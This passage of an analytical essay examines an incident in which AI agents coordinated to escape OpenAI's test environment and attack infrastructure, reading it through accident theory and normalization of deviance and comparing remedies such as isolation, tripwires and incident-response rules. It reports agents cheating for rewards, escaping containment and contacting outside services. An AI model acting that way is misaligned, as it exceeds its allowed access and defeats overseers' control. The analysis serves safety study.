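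The incident fits neither theory well. Perrow and the Berkeley researchers both wrote mainly about people trying to run a system properly. In a system accident, failures combine by chance, but these agents were searching for combinations that would work. Suppose one of 100,000 possible sequences of actions leads out of a test environment. Somebody making random mistakes would probably never find it. If 1,200 agents each try 100 sequences at random, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70 percent. If they share their results and never repeat a failed attempt, they are certain to succeed, because together they can try 120,000 sequences. A safety estimate based on how often parts fail by accident would be far too optimistic for such a system.

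The agents developed some habits of a well-run crew. They divided up the work, used words like "HOLD" and "STOP" to avoid disrupting one another, and sometimes vetoed a proposal. These measures did not always work, and one agent complained that others had ignored its requests to pause. But better coordination made these agents more dangerous, because the five practices help a group whose goal is acceptable, and both theories mostly assume that it is.

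OpenAI set the scope of the independent investigation and could remove non-public information from the published report. It paid no fee but provided free use of its models, worth about $400,000. The team relied heavily on AI agents to read some 1,300 very long transcripts, and it admits these agents were often unreliable. The findings are good evidence about what the agents did during the incident, but they do not confirm OpenAI's account of the warnings, because the company's safeguards and response were outside the scope.

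### Welcoming accidents or getting used to them

*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident*, an essay by a writer working on a history of hacking, compares the incident with the Morris worm of 1988, a program that a Cornell student released to measure the size of the early internet. A bug made it spread much faster than he intended, and it disabled about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. Administrators who mostly did not know one another improvised a defence overnight. The accident led to the first Computer Emergency Response Team, which began with four part-time workers, and then to about fifteen years of slow work on standards and trust between such teams. The essay concludes that people should expect incidents like the one at Hugging Face and even welcome them, because they let people prepare for deliberate attacks.

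Perrow also expected accidents, but he did not recommend learning from them when the worst possible accident would be intolerable. The essay's advice is reasonable for accidents as mild as the Morris worm, but it depends on mild accidents coming first and on companies responding to them. OpenAI had several weeks of milder warnings before July.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues worry in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) that companies will get used to such warnings. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance in her study of the Challenger disaster. People break a safety norm, nothing terrible happens, and they gradually come to see the practice as normal. NASA's engineers had seen the shuttle's rubber seals erode on earlier flights, but each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. By the night before the disaster, the engineers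 who wanted to delay had to prove that the launch was unsafe.

Barkett and colleagues identify four causes. Competition makes safety work look like an obstacle, past success creates false confidence, the division of labour keeps information from those who need it, and regulators grow too close to the companies they oversee. They find all four at AI developers. They also apply the idea to Three Mile Island, where operators were used to handling small anomalies informally, and say this reading complements Perrow's.

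Their paper mentions the July incident only briefly, but OpenAI's record fits part of the argument, since news of the message board had not reached the leaders who had to act in July. The advice of 27 June could also mean that staff needed proof of danger before they would stop a run. However, NASA watched its seals erode for years, while OpenAI's warnings all came within eight weeks, which is little time for a habit to form. The on-call staff may therefore have misjudged a new situation.

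OpenAI's training of the agents may be a closer parallel. The company found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings for ways to cheat during one training run, and had sometimes earned rewards for it. Each reward made similar behaviour more likely, much as each safe flight made the next approval easier.

Barkett and colleagues accept that their evidence is consistent with normalization but does not prove it, and that they chose cases that had ended in disaster. They propose a test that could tell normalization from learning. A company that is learning should change its safety policies in response to new safety information, while one that is getting used to danger should change them in response to its competitors. OpenAI tightened its rules after July, which looks like learning, but relaxing them when a rival released a better model would look like normalization.

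### Are AI developers high-reliability organizations?

OpenAI's record is too short and too troubled for it to count as a high-reliability organization. It also lacks a stable technology, one of the main conditions. OpenAI began training the new models in May and June, and one of them drove most of the attack in July. Nobody could have had more than a few weeks to learn how it behaved.

Some parts of the company may be much more reliable than others. In early experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the same instructions and software as the versions customers use. This is the company's own result, but it suggests that the danger is greatest in research, where the newest models run with the fewest safeguards. Outsiders also see less of that work, so it faces less of the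 public pressure that kept operators at Diablo Canyon careful.

After the incident, OpenAI paused some training, moved staff to safety work and delayed its largest planned training run. A high-reliability organization would take the same steps, but it would take them even after a near miss.

Sceptics doubt that practices from aviation or medicine would help AI companies much. Pilots and surgeons mostly repeat tasks they understand well, so they can write useful checklists and soon find out when something goes wrong. Researchers training a new kind of model do not know what to put on a checklist. If a company adopts expensive procedures that do not suit its work, its staff may follow them only for show and learn to ignore them, which would itself be normalization of deviance.

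This is a good argument against copying checklists, but some practices do not depend on knowing the danger in advance. Whatever the technology, staff can report mistakes without fear of punishment, and junior people can contradict senior ones. They can also stop a run when nobody has shown that an alert is harmless, which OpenAI's staff did not do in June.

### Comparing the remedies

The remedy closest to Perrow's advice is to remove connections. OpenAI has taken the shared service out of its test environment, restricted internet access, and begun to put two separate layers of network isolation around high-risk work. Removing a connection is better than guarding it because agents can't misuse a connection that doesn't exist. But agents need software to do realistic tasks, so complete isolation would make some tests less informative. OpenAI is also adding sensors, tripwires and automatic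 testers, but each new part may affect others in unexpected ways. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

OpenAI's second remedy is a centralized incident response. The company is defining which kinds of behaviour staff must report, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof that seems to have applied on 27 June. The new process could also ease Perrow's authority dilemma if OpenAI lets any responder stop a run but requires senior approval to restart it, which suits work that can be stopped with little loss.

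Agents can still do a lot in thirty minutes. Over the five days that Wijk and colleagues studied, they posted an average of about 270 messages and files every half hour. OpenAI wants severe alerts to eventually shut down the activity automatically, as Bainbridge recommended for failures that happen too fast for people to respond.

The new rules may already have failed once. According to California's complaint, an agent escaped its test environment during a training run on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before reviewers intervened. If that is true, staff either did not class the alert as severe or did not follow the 30-minute rule, and specifying in writing who may stop a run was not enough to get it stopped promptly.

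A third remedy, proposed by David Victor in the Los Angeles Times, is peer review modelled on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Victor thinks the institute succeeded because it focused on learning about risks and left punishment to regulators, and because the industry supplied inspectors who knew what to look for. Nuclear companies also feared that one firm's accident would ruin them all.

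Victor sees several obstacles to self-regulation in the AI industry. Companies will not want to lend their best engineers or reveal their methods to rivals, and a company that refuses to join can undermine the others. Industries usually regulate themselves partly because they fear the government will otherwise do it, and Victor doubts the American government can still make this threat credible. He suggests starting with a few large companies in the United States. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies, but Victor thinks this arrangement is not independent enough.

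Barkett and colleagues want oversight to be more independent of the industry than Victor does. They recommend outside evaluators who do not depend on developers for money or access, and an investigator like the National Transportation Safety Board, which examines American air accidents and publishes its findings in full. They also want each company to have a safety team that can halt a release without being overruled by managers under pressure to ship. Victor's inspectors would probably understand the technology better, but they would come from an industry that shares an interest in avoiding bad publicity.

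An inspector who visits occasionally could not have responded to the alert of 27 June. Peer review would be more useful for finding problems that develop slowly, before a test begins. An engineer from another company might have asked in the spring why OpenAI's isolated agents all used one service, unless their own company had built its tests the same way.
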